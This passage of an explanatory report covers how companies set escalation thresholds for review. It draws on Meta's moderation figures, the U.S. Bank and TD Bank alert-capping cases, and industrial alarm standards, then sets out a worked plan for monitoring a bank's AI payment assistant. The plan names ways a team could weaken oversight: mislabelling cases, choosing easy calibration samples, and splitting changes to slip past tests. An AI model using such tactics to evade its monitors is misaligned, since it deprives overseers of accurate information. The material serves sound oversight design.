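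If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta's staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion. A fine near the maximum would exceed a full year's revenue from the ads with clear signs of fraud, reversing the comparison staff made in 2024.

### More confidence before removing posts

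Meta announced a separate change to its moderation of ordinary posts in January 2025, and this time published results. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. To reduce these mistakes, it raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes and gave others more information. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports.

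Mistaken removals in the United States fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and by more than 75% since the effort began, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta tracks the remaining harm by *prevalence*, its estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, it rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content changed the most.

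| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
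| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the one from late 2024, but Meta changed how reviewers labelled its samples in between, so part of the rise may not be real. The first two increases are better evidence because Meta acknowledged that its policy changes had contributed to both, even though it had every reason to present the new policy as a success. Meta said it then took measures to limit the increase.

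Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of presenting the first results as a victory. Social Media Today went further about the second set, arguing that less enforcement means more harm. That conclusion is too broad for the data, since prevalence was flat in most categories. Still, a small change in prevalence can mean a large number of views on platforms this large.

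### What Meta's own figures can establish

Counting mistakes has the same weakness as counting blocks, because a company can make fewer mistakes by enforcing less. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it later removes only 375, 10% of them wrongly, its mistakes fall by 75%, but its correct removals fall from 850 to about 340. Meta reported that in early 2025 it acted on less content in a range of policy areas, and that it found a smaller share of that content before a user reported it.

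Later reports give *precision*, the share of removals that were correct, which accounts for changes in volume. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. In mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80–90%, so the improvement may be much smaller than the 75% drop in mistakes in the United States suggests. The figures may also cover different countries and types of content. Precision does not measure how much violating content Meta missed.

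The company's newer figures on scams also leave out the ads it never removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 159 million scam ads removed during 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% would be the same if Meta had left up another 159 million scam ads that nobody noticed.

Some later changes reduced one kind of error without obviously increasing the other. In the first half of 2026, Meta used language models to find nudity and sexual content that its systems had been missing on Facebook. The prevalence of such content fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision stayed at about 91%. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* also reports that the company's AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A better classifier should produce gains like these, although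 Meta again measured them itself.

Meta has begun using AI to measure the prevalence of violating content. This may make the estimates more consistent and let the company check larger samples. But if similar models both remove content and measure what remains, they may miss the same posts, and the estimates would then be too low.

The value of an outside check depends on the sample it examines. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers, and its staff worked out which words Japanese regulators were using to look for scams in its public ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found, until they went four days without finding any. Stone said that this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, so people in Japan gained some protection. But regulators using those searches saw only the part of the problem that Meta had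 cleaned up. A random sample of all the ads shown in Japan would have been much harder to prepare for.

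## Bank monitoring: alert limits set by staffing

Internal records show that, to avoid hiring more investigators, U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, limited how many suspicious customers its software could flag. Later reviews counted some of what the bank missed. The documents on Meta's revenue limit, by contrast, leave its effect uncertain.

### From transaction to report

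The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to look for signs of money laundering and other financial crime. A large bank does this with software that checks transactions against a set of rules, often called scenarios. One rule might flag repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, since banks have to report cash transactions above that amount. When a customer's transactions match a rule, the software creates an alert. An analyst reads it and either closes it or passes it on for investigation.

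If a bank has reason to suspect a crime behind transactions worth $5,000 or more, it must file a *suspicious activity report*, generally within 30 days. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, where police and prosecutors can search for it.

An alert is an escalation, but it usually comes after the payment has gone through, so a false positive wastes an analyst's time without delaying the customer. When monitoring misses a suspicious payment, investigators don't receive a report that might have helped them.

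### A fixed number of alerts each month

According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank limited its software to a set number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014. The Justice Department's complaint against the bank, filed the same day, says that one tool scored unusual events for risk, totaled the scores for each account or customer, and flagged those with the highest totals until it reached the monthly limit. The software's seller had recommended using a fixed number. The limit fell from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

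The limit set the threshold at the score of the 500th riskiest customer. Like any cap on totals, it would have raised the threshold if more customers had started laundering money.

A second tool ran 22 detection rules, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. The bank's "90-day rule" also stopped these rules from flagging an account again within 90 days of an earlier alert. Some of these repeats followed an alert that had led to a report, unlike the repeated drug alerts that doctors had already dismissed. A review of just three detection rules estimated that the 90-day rule had hidden about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

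For much of this period, the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. It had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this a risk. In December 2009, the officer who ran the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The anti-money-laundering officer expected alerts to rise by 47%, and asked again in 2010 to discuss hiring. According to FinCEN, the chief compliance officer instead fitted the monitoring to the staff the bank already had.

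### What the bank's own tests found

Starting in 2007, U.S. Bank checked the limits on its detection rules with below-threshold testing, which sampled transactions that had just missed an alert. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The Justice Department's complaint gives a range of 30% to 80%.

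At a 50% yield, investigators could have filed one more report for every two additional alerts they read. Keeping the threshold there makes sense only if one report isn't worth the work of reading two alerts. If the bank had considered a report worth the work of reading 20 alerts, it should have kept lowering the threshold until only about one additional alert in 20 led to a report.

In the worked example with bell curves, a request that scores about 3.3 has a 50% chance of being harmful. A threshold set at that score catches about 10% of harmful requests, compared with 44% under the 2% cap. The bank's scores will not have followed the same curves, so its detection rate may have been quite different. But a yield of 50% just below a limit is strong evidence that the limit is too tight.

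It is weaker evidence of how much the bank missed in total, because yields usually decrease with distance below the threshold. Later reviews, which used different samples and standards, found lower yields.

| Cases reviewed | Number reviewed | Share that led to a report or seemed to deserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's tests just below the limits on its rules, year to November 2011 | Not published | 50% on average |
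| Consultant's sample of accounts below the limits on the rules, 2013 | 68 | 38% |
| Consultant's sample of accounts below the limit on the scoring tool | 97 | 22% |
| All additional alerts from the bank's later look-back reviews | 24,179 | 9% |

The consultant used a looser standard than the bank, counting any account whose activity it could not reasonably explain. The last row also includes customers and money transfers that the bank missed for reasons other than the caps.

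Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds after seeing the test results, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they showed a problem it was not fixing. The programme's officer had written in 2009 that a regulator could "very easily argue" that the results called for more alerts. Acting on the results would have meant hiring people, so managers who wanted to hold down staffing had a reason to end the tests.

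### The later reviews

In 2015 U.S. Bank agreed to an order from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), under which it re-examined old transactions. These *look-back* reviews covered 1.7 billion transactions in ordinary deposit accounts and smaller groups of cash and money transfers. As a result, the bank filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth more than $700 million.

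| Reason for the miss | Late reports | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limits | 1,528 | More than $310 million |
| Poor checks on high-risk customers | 162 | More than $380 million |
| Unmonitored transfers through Western Union | 431 | More than $12 million |

The alert limits account for 72% of the late reports but less than half of the money involved. These counts are incomplete because each review covered about six months, and the bank had kept its limits for at least five years.

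The Western Union transfers are an example of harm that below-threshold testing cannot find. Until 2014 the bank let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches, but it never ran their transfers through its monitoring software. Without scores, the transfers could not appear in a sample of cases that scored just below a limit.

### Warnings and penalties

The OCC warned U.S. Bank several times that fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff would get the bank into trouble. Managers responded by hiding the caps on alerts. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them. A 2013 memo described the programme as an attempt to "pull the wool over the eyes" of the OCC.

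That year, staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive warning that alert caps could cause the bank to miss suspicious activity and be fined. The chief compliance officer deleted the references to the caps and added favourable information.

The OCC had also recommended an independent review of the software. The employee who ran the software wrote the review himself and had a colleague sign it. He told the colleague that an outside audit would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "you are sufficient" until regulators forced the bank to pay for one.

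The bank began to fix its monitoring in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers. In February 2018 FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty. The OCC imposed $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges. Part of the forfeiture counted towards FinCEN's penalty, so these sums overlap. Bethencourt reports a total of more than $613 million in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*.

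In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate. Personal liability changes an executive's incentives, because the bank keeps the savings from a cap but the executive who maintained it pays part of the penalty.

Much of this account comes from the authorities that penalised the bank, and they had reason to describe its conduct harshly. However, U.S. Bank admitted a set of facts in the settlement, and its parent admitted wilfully failing to maintain an effective programme. The staff notes and memos were also written before any penalty, by people who had to work within the caps.

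### TD Bank and the flat budget

Another bank reached a similar result by limiting its budget. TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges including conspiracy to launder money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from one year to the next. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

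TD Bank reduced the number of alerts mainly by leaving transactions out of its monitoring software. It did not monitor most cheques or any domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries payrolls and automatic bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Many of these were low-risk, so the figure does not measure how much crime the bank missed. FinCEN estimated that the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

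Some of the bank's monitoring could hardly detect anything. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two existing rules that flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so customers could almost never trigger an alert through Zelle alone. A list of monitored products would have included Zelle, and bank executives told the OCC that they were monitoring it.

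A senior executive had explained the U.S. Bank case to colleagues and said that TD Bank tested below each threshold to see whether it was missing reports. But the bank had effectively stopped such testing by early 2018, and from then until 2022 it tested only one of about 40 rules. The Justice Department attributes this to competing priorities and limited resources.

Staff also fell behind on the alerts they did receive. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the global head of the programme responded with a proposal that included looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". He and the senior US officer had listed staying within the flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind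 of neglect, since a flat budget was easier to document than reports that nobody had filed.

Useless alerts contributed to the problem. In 2019 a consultant told TD Bank that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not focus on high-risk customers. Better rules could have helped, but the bank postponed developing them to save money.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The leader of one network had tried many banks and said TD Bank had by far the most permissive procedures. The bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion in total, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

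### New York's attempt to ban staffing-based limits

In December 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) proposed a rule, known as Part 504, that would bar banks from changing their monitoring programmes to avoid filing reports or because they lacked the resources to review the alerts, as U.S. Bank had done.

Banks objected that the ban would stop them from removing false positives. Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule* describes their concern that they would have to keep flagging innocent customers and file unnecessary reports. The concern was reasonable, because a bank that improves a rule to flag fewer innocent customers will file fewer reports, and an examiner might have trouble distinguishing that change from an attempt to save on staff.

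NYDFS dropped the ban from the final rule, which took effect in January 2017. Instead, a bank that finds part of its programme in need of material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and let the regulator inspect the documents, as shown in NYDFS's comparison of the draft and final texts, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*. The regulator also softened the annual sign-off, as Fisch and Boucher explain in *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016). The draft would have required one senior officer to certify compliance, with possible criminal penalties for a false statement. The final rule lets the board or senior officers confirm compliance to the best of their knowledge, and does not mention criminal penalties.

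The final text kept the duties that an alert limit set by staffing would probably violate. The version on Justia, current to March 2024, still requires thresholds designed to detect suspicious activity, ongoing analysis of whether those thresholds remain relevant, enough funding for a compliant programme, and qualified people to review alerts. A bank that raises a threshold because it has too few analysts no longer breaks an explicit ban, but it would have trouble showing that it had met the funding and staffing requirements.

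### Federal guidance and the argument over false alerts

Federal examiners have a similar standard. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) writes common procedures for the agencies that supervise banks. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* tells examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" leaves room for a bank to consider its capacity along with risk. In the accompanying overview, FFIEC expects managers to test their thresholds periodically and explain why those thresholds suit the bank's risks, and expects someone independent to check the system. FFIEC also accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

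The U.S. Bank case gives some support to the banks' complaint about false alerts. Of the 24,179 additional alerts in the look-back reviews, 91% led to no report, even though the bank had been monitoring too little.

The law also encourages banks to file too many reports. A bank that wilfully fails to file one can owe a penalty of at least $25,000, while federal law shields it from private lawsuits over the reports it does file, so a cautious bank will file when in doubt. Reports are based on suspicion, and many of the customers involved may have done nothing wrong. The 50% yield in U.S. Bank's below-threshold test therefore means that half the sampled cases met the legal standard for reporting, not that half involved crimes.

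Recent changes have moved towards the banks' position. In an October 2025 FAQ on reporting, quoted in Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*, regulators said banks do not have to document a decision not to file a report. This saves time on false alerts but may leave less evidence for checking later whether analysts closed the right alerts. The OCC's *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025) lets examiners of smaller banks rely on a bank's own independent testing if they judge it adequate. Under the same procedures, adequate staffing is a sign that the compliance officer has suitable resources.

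A proposal from April 2026 would go further. FinCEN (2026) wants banks to direct resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas and move away from a "check-the-box" exercise. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* adds that auditors should not substitute their own judgement for a bank's risk-based design decisions. The public could comment until 9 June 2026. A final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it (Debevoise, *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness*, 2026), so banks would not have to follow it before mid-2027.

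The proposal treats the design of a programme separately from its day-to-day operation. A fixed monthly number of alerts would probably count as a design flaw, because it is unrelated to risk. Having too few analysts might count as an operational failure, and regulators would then have to show that it was among the most serious. Much would depend on whether banks tested the thresholds they raised. A bank that finds almost nothing reportable just below a threshold has good grounds for raising it, and its analysts can then work on riskier customers. U.S. Bank, however, had evidence of reportable activity below its thresholds.

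### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company could easily repeat U.S. Bank's mistake. If its reviewers can read 500 cases a month, it might send them the 500 with the highest scores and treat everything else as safe. Below-threshold testing, adapted for AI systems, could reveal the error. The company could also easily repeat TD Bank's mistake, for example by giving an assistant a new tool without monitoring the tool's actions.

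False positives do more harm in many AI products than in bank monitoring. An analyst can investigate a bank customer for weeks without delaying a payment, but a blocked request leaves the user without an answer, and an AI agent may have to stop work until someone approves its next step. A yield that would justify more alerts at a bank may therefore not justify blocking more requests, though it could still justify having people review more conversations afterwards.

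The largest difference between banks and AI companies is legal. Banks must report suspicious activity, and examiners can demand their records. Most companies that deploy AI have no general duty to report harmful requests, and no examiner who can ask what scored just below their thresholds. An AI company that stopped its below-threshold tests might never have to explain why. U.S. Bank kept its alert caps for at least five years despite a legal duty to report and repeated warnings from its regulator.

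Regulators could also measure some of the damage at U.S. Bank because the old transactions still existed. The bank's reviews went back to July 2012, more than three years before the order that required them. A company that deleted its records after 30 days, the storage period Anthropic set when it launched Fable 5, could not do a six-month review like U.S. Bank's.

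## How to set a target without weakening oversight

Refineries and chemical plants also limit alarms, but their standards call for a different remedy from the one U.S. Bank chose. When operators receive too many alarms, the plant is supposed to find and fix the cause rather than hide the alarms that look least urgent. A company that deploys AI can set an escalation target on the same principle.

### How industrial plants limit alarms

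In 1994 lightning disrupted the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, operators then received an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours and failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. The vessel overfilled, which led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. HSE, the British safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

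Two documents turn these principles into numbers. EEMUA 191 is a British guide, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024)), and ISA-18.2 is an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from both:

- Each operator receives about one alarm every ten minutes, because that is roughly how long it takes to assess a problem, act and see whether the action worked.
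- The system spends less than 1% of the time in a "flood", which starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes.
- About 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

A plant that misses these targets usually starts with its "bad actors", which are alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, for instance because of faulty hardware. If that isn't enough, a team from several disciplines reviews every alarm and records why it exists. The team can replay the past month's alarms to estimate what a proposed change would have done. Operators may silence a nuisance alarm for a limited time, but the plant tracks silenced alarms, and permanent changes need approval.

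Some industrial plants set two numbers for alarm rates, a target and a higher limit that requires action. A table in an article hosted by Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives an example target of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day and an action limit of 432. The version in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering advises plants that exceed either number to ask what is contributing to the problem and what to do about it.

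These benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. They are a precedent for limiting alarms by redesign, but they are not proof that plants meeting the targets have fewer accidents. AI deployers also face attackers, who can learn which alerts a company has silenced.

### An invented bank

Suppose an outside vendor runs an AI assistant that carries out payments for an online bank's customers. Customers send it 200,000 payment requests a month. A classifier scores each request for signs that an impostor is using the account. If the score reaches a threshold, the system escalates the payment to a reviewer, who approves or stops it.

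Managers have capped escalations at 3% of payment requests, or 6,000 a month, and the system is at the cap. Reviewers stop 1,200 of the escalated payments as fraudulent and approve the other 4,800. Nobody checks the payments that score below the escalation threshold.

### Step 1: Limit false positives, by severity and user group

The bank first replaces its cap on total blocks with a cap on false positives, so that a wave of fraud no longer forces the threshold up. It then sets a separate limit for each kind of harm.

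| What the system looks for | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| Signs that a customer is in danger, for example because someone is forcing them to pay | None |
| An impostor making a payment | 2.5% of harmless payments |
| An impostor changing a mailing preference | 0.2% of harmless changes |

The most serious category has no limit on escalations because someone could die if a single case is missed. Exempting it means the bank has to pay for specialists to handle these cases. If these cases share a queue with payment fraud, a rush of false alarms about danger will delay everything else.

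Limits can also be stricter for more severe responses. For email filtering, Bista and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of legitimate emails that face any intervention, 1% on the share that reach a specialist or are automatically blocked, and 0.5% on the share that are automatically blocked. Staff can reverse automatic blocks.

An average escalation rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose new customers make 20,000 of the bank's payments but account for 1,800 of the 4,800 escalated payments that reviewers approve. The system is escalating about 9% of new customers' harmless payments and less than 2% of everyone else's. A limit of 5% for any group would require the bank to investigate. Raising the threshold for new customers would meet that limit but encourage fraudsters to open new accounts. An extra identity check when a customer joins would be a better solution because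 it gives the classifier more information.

A team could meet these limits by changing labels. If staff label a threatened customer's case as an ordinary payment problem, it moves from the exempt category to a limited one. A sudden drop in exempt cases, with no change in the product or its customers, is a warning sign. The bank needs someone outside the team to relabel a sample of cases, which takes staff time every month.

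The argument for capping false positives instead of totals is mathematical. The evidence for separating cases by severity comes from hospitals, where doctors accepted more alerts when the software ranked them. Both ideas are still only proposals for AI assistants.

### Step 2: Derive the number from costs and capacity

The bank estimates that a false positive costs it £10, made up of £3 in staff time and £7 for the customer's delay and annoyance. A missed fraud costs £490 on average. Under Elkan's cost rule, the bank should escalate any payment whose chance of being fraudulent is at least

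10 / (10 + 490) = 2%.

If a miss cost half as much, the figure would be 3.9%, and if it cost twice as much, 1%. The bank should publish all three figures internally, because whoever chooses the costs also chooses the threshold. Turan similarly notes that in his own simulation, escalating everything would not have been the cheapest policy if the cost ratio had been less extreme than 50 to 1.

The bank then estimates that each of its seven reviewers can handle 50 cases a day with care, which gives a total of 7,000 cases in a month of 20 working days. It reserves 500 of these for the tests in step 3. It allows for 1,500 real frauds among the remaining 6,500, which leaves room for 5,000 false positives, or about 2.5% of harmless payments.

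The figure of 50 cases a day is a guess until the bank tests it, for example by varying reviewers' workload and measuring how many known frauds they catch. If costs justify escalating more cases than reviewers can read, the bank should record the difference as a staff shortage.

#### Turning the limit into a threshold

A method called *conformal calibration* can set a threshold that keeps false positives within a limit, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It compares each new request with a set of n requests already confirmed as harmless:

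p = (1 + number of confirmed harmless requests that scored at least as high) / (n + 1).

The system escalates the new request if p is at or below the limit. With 1,000 confirmed payments and a limit of 2.5%, the bank escalates a payment only if at most 24 of the 1,000 scored at least as high. If new harmless payments resemble the confirmed ones, the chance of escalating any one of them is at most 2.5%.

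This guarantee is an average over all the sets of confirmed payments the bank might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a higher rate. Bista and colleagues tested a 1% limit using sets of 100 emails. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, but some sets exceeded the limit. The rate varied less with sets of 1,000 emails, and they recommend full human review until a company has collected at least that many.

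The guarantee can also fail when the traffic changes. Bista and colleagues calibrated one filter on emails from the energy company Enron and tested it on legitimate mail from another collection. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, more than double the limit. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, advises platforms to measure false positives on a sample of their own traffic.

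The bank's team can game the method through its choice of confirmed payments. Payments that reviewers have already approved are the easiest to collect, but they all scored above the old threshold. Calibrating on them would set the new threshold far too high, and the false-positive rate would look excellent. A live false-positive rate well below 2.5% can therefore be a warning sign unless the classifier has improved. A random sample of all payments avoids this problem but takes longer to check.

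Conformal calibration has a mathematical proof and some experimental support, but it does not limit misses. Bista and colleagues advise rejecting a classifier if it misses too much when it meets the false-positive limit.

### Step 3: Pair the cap with a ceiling on misses

The bank now needs to know what its threshold lets through. It has reviewers examine a random sample of 400 from the 20,000 payments a month that score just below the threshold, and mixes the sample in with their ordinary cases so that the reviewers can't tell them apart. Each payment takes six minutes to review, so the sample takes 40 hours and costs about £1,200.

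Suppose 12 of the 400 (3%) are fraudulent. That suggests about 600 missed frauds a month in the band. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%, or roughly 310 to 1,040 frauds a month.

Under the cost rule, a payment is worth reviewing if it has at least a 2% chance of being fraudulent, so the bank allows missed frauds to make up no more than 2% of the payments in the band, or 400 a month. The estimate of 600 is above that limit, but its interval extends below 400, so a manager who did not want to act could call the result inconclusive.

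To prevent this, the bank decides beforehand that it meets the ceiling only if the whole interval lies below 2%. A sample of 400 payments then passes with at most two frauds. This test is strict, since a band in which only 1% of payments were fraudulent would fail about three times in four. The rule gives the bank a reason to check more payments, because a sample of 2,000 could pass with about 27 frauds, and the same band would then pass about 95% of the time.

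A team could still hide misses by choosing a band far below the threshold, where there is little fraud to find, or by asking reviewers to count doubtful payments as legitimate. If reviewers find little fraud in the samples while customers report more of it, the test isn't working. The bank should also examine some of the other 174,000 payments, because testing a band just below the threshold cannot find fraud that the classifier scores as very low risk.

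This step has good evidence behind it. Below-threshold testing exposed U.S. Bank's problem years before regulators acted, although the bank ignored the results.

#### Planting test cases

Random samples are of little use for rare harms. Suppose two payments a month are made under threat and score just below the threshold. A monthly sample of 400 from the 20,000 has about a 4% chance of including either one. The bank would find such a case about once every two years, so it could conclude almost nothing from samples that contained none.

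People also miss visible dangers more often when those dangers are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did, partly because they became less willing to report a target.

Airports deal with both problems by showing screeners fake threats. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance.

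Planted cases can also improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers added trials with a planted T or a known answer, and gave feedback after them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without more false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for a T or an O, and the benefit was larger for the letter that the researchers planted more often. A bank that plants only impostors may therefore do little to help reviewers notice customers under threat.

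Each month, the bank plants 80 test payments that imitate fraud and makes sure that none can move real money. The classifier escalates 60, and reviewers stop 48 of those, or 80%. If reviewers catch real fraud at the same rate, the 1,200 frauds they stopped were among about 1,500 that reached them, and they approved the other 300. The bank's records count those 300 as false positives, which made the classifier look less accurate than it was.

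The usefulness of planted cases depends on the people or models that write them. In the *SITO* tests, the commercial filter caught 94% and 90% of harmful messages written by two families of AI models, but only 68% of those written by a third. Reviewers may also learn to spot planted cases. The bank should have someone outside the team write the cases, base some of them on real fraud, and change them often. If reviewers catch nearly every planted case while real losses rise, the planted cases have become too easy.

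Anthropic's study of Claude Code users showed that planting can work for AI oversight, at least among paid testers. Planting could be especially useful where people see very little of what a system does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of its internal AI agents' work each week. After automated filtering, people review about 50 a week. At that pace, reading a sample of 400 would take about eight weeks.

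### Step 4: Decide in advance what happens at the limit

The test in step 3 conflicts with the false-positive limit. Suppose 9 of the 12 frauds in the sample came from the highest-scoring quarter of the band. Those 5,000 payments would contain about 450 frauds a month, and lowering the threshold to include them would leave about 150 in the rest of the band. But reviewers would have 11,000 cases instead of 6,000, and the false-positive rate would rise from 2.3% to 4.6%, well above the 2.5% limit.

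The change is still worth making. If reviewers stop 80% of the additional frauds, they prevent about £176,000 of losses a month, at a cost of about £47,000 in staff time and customer delay. The bank's plan lists four ways to handle the extra reviews.

| Response | At the bank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | Hire five people to read the additional 5,000 cases | Recruitment and training take months |
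| Slow the service | Hold those 5,000 payments for a day and ask the customers to confirm them | About 4,550 honest customers wait |
| Narrow the product | Stop the assistant from paying new recipients for a week after a customer changes phone number | Some customers have to call staff instead |
| Improve the classifier | Find and remove the most common cause of false positives | The new version needs testing |

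The last option resembles a plant's search for bad actors. If the bank finds that customers travelling abroad account for 1,500 of its false positives, it could let them register trips in its app. That might free reviewers to read up to 1,500 payments from the top of the band. The bank would have to check some of the payments it no longer escalates, since fraudsters might register trips too.

Adding reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't bring the false-positive rate back under 2.5%. The bank based that limit on the size of its team, so it should recalculate the limit after hiring. Otherwise, the old limit will keep the system from escalating enough cases to make use of the reviewers it is paying for.

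A sudden attack needs a faster response. If the number of frauds above the original threshold tripled to 4,500, the false-positive rate would stay within its limit, but reviewers would receive about 9,000 cases when they can handle only 6,500. The bank could set the system to delay risky payments automatically once the queue reaches 6,500. Staff would then not have to weigh customers' complaints against fraud losses during an attack.

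The bank can still raise the threshold, but only with separate approval from someone whose bonus does not depend on the escalation rate. The request should state how many frauds the bank expects to miss as a result. If 10% of the 1,000 lowest-scoring escalations are fraudulent, dropping those cases would let through about 80 frauds a month that reviewers now stop, at a cost of about £39,000. Approval should expire after a set time, as permission to silence an alarm does. If the bank keeps renewing the approval, that suggests it has adopted the higher threshold permanently without acknowledging it.

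Slowing the service can also hide a loss of oversight. If customers abandon delayed payments before a reviewer sees them, the queue shrinks and the bank appears to have solved the problem. The bank should therefore count abandoned payments separately. Industrial alarm standards provide a precedent for planning responses in advance, but the specific rules for the bank are proposals.

### Step 5: Log and retest every change

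Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model can loosen the system as much as raising the threshold can. The bank therefore logs all three kinds of change in the same place, along with who made each change and why. It also keeps old versions to compare with new ones.

Suppose the vendor tells the assistant to complete payments with fewer questions. A tester switches off the classifier and runs 500 known fraudulent requests through the old and new versions. The old version attempts 25 of the payments and the new one attempts 60, so the rate of harmful compliance has risen from 5% to 12%. The bank's usual figures would have shown an improvement, because the threshold hasn't moved and honest customers are probably happier.

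The bank has to test every retrained version, even if the training data stay the same. Any change to the classifier also breaks the conformal guarantee. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version, then scoring a fresh set of confirmed harmless examples and recalculating the threshold before release.

The tester should not report to the person responsible for the escalation target, to avoid a self-written review like U.S. Bank's, and should have the power to restore the old version. Independent testing adds salary costs and delays releases. It can also fail if the team tunes the system to the test requests, so the tester should keep some requests secret and replace them regularly. A team could also split one large change into ten small ones that each pass. Comparing every new version with last year's, as well as last month's, would reveal the total effect.

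The experiments on prompts and fine-tuning are strong evidence that such changes need testing. There is less evidence on how well independent testers resist pressure from a company's managers.

#### Detecting changes in traffic

The system can also become less safe when nobody has changed it, because customers or attackers behave differently. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with an earlier set. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

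D = max |share of recent scores up to x − share of earlier scores up to x|,

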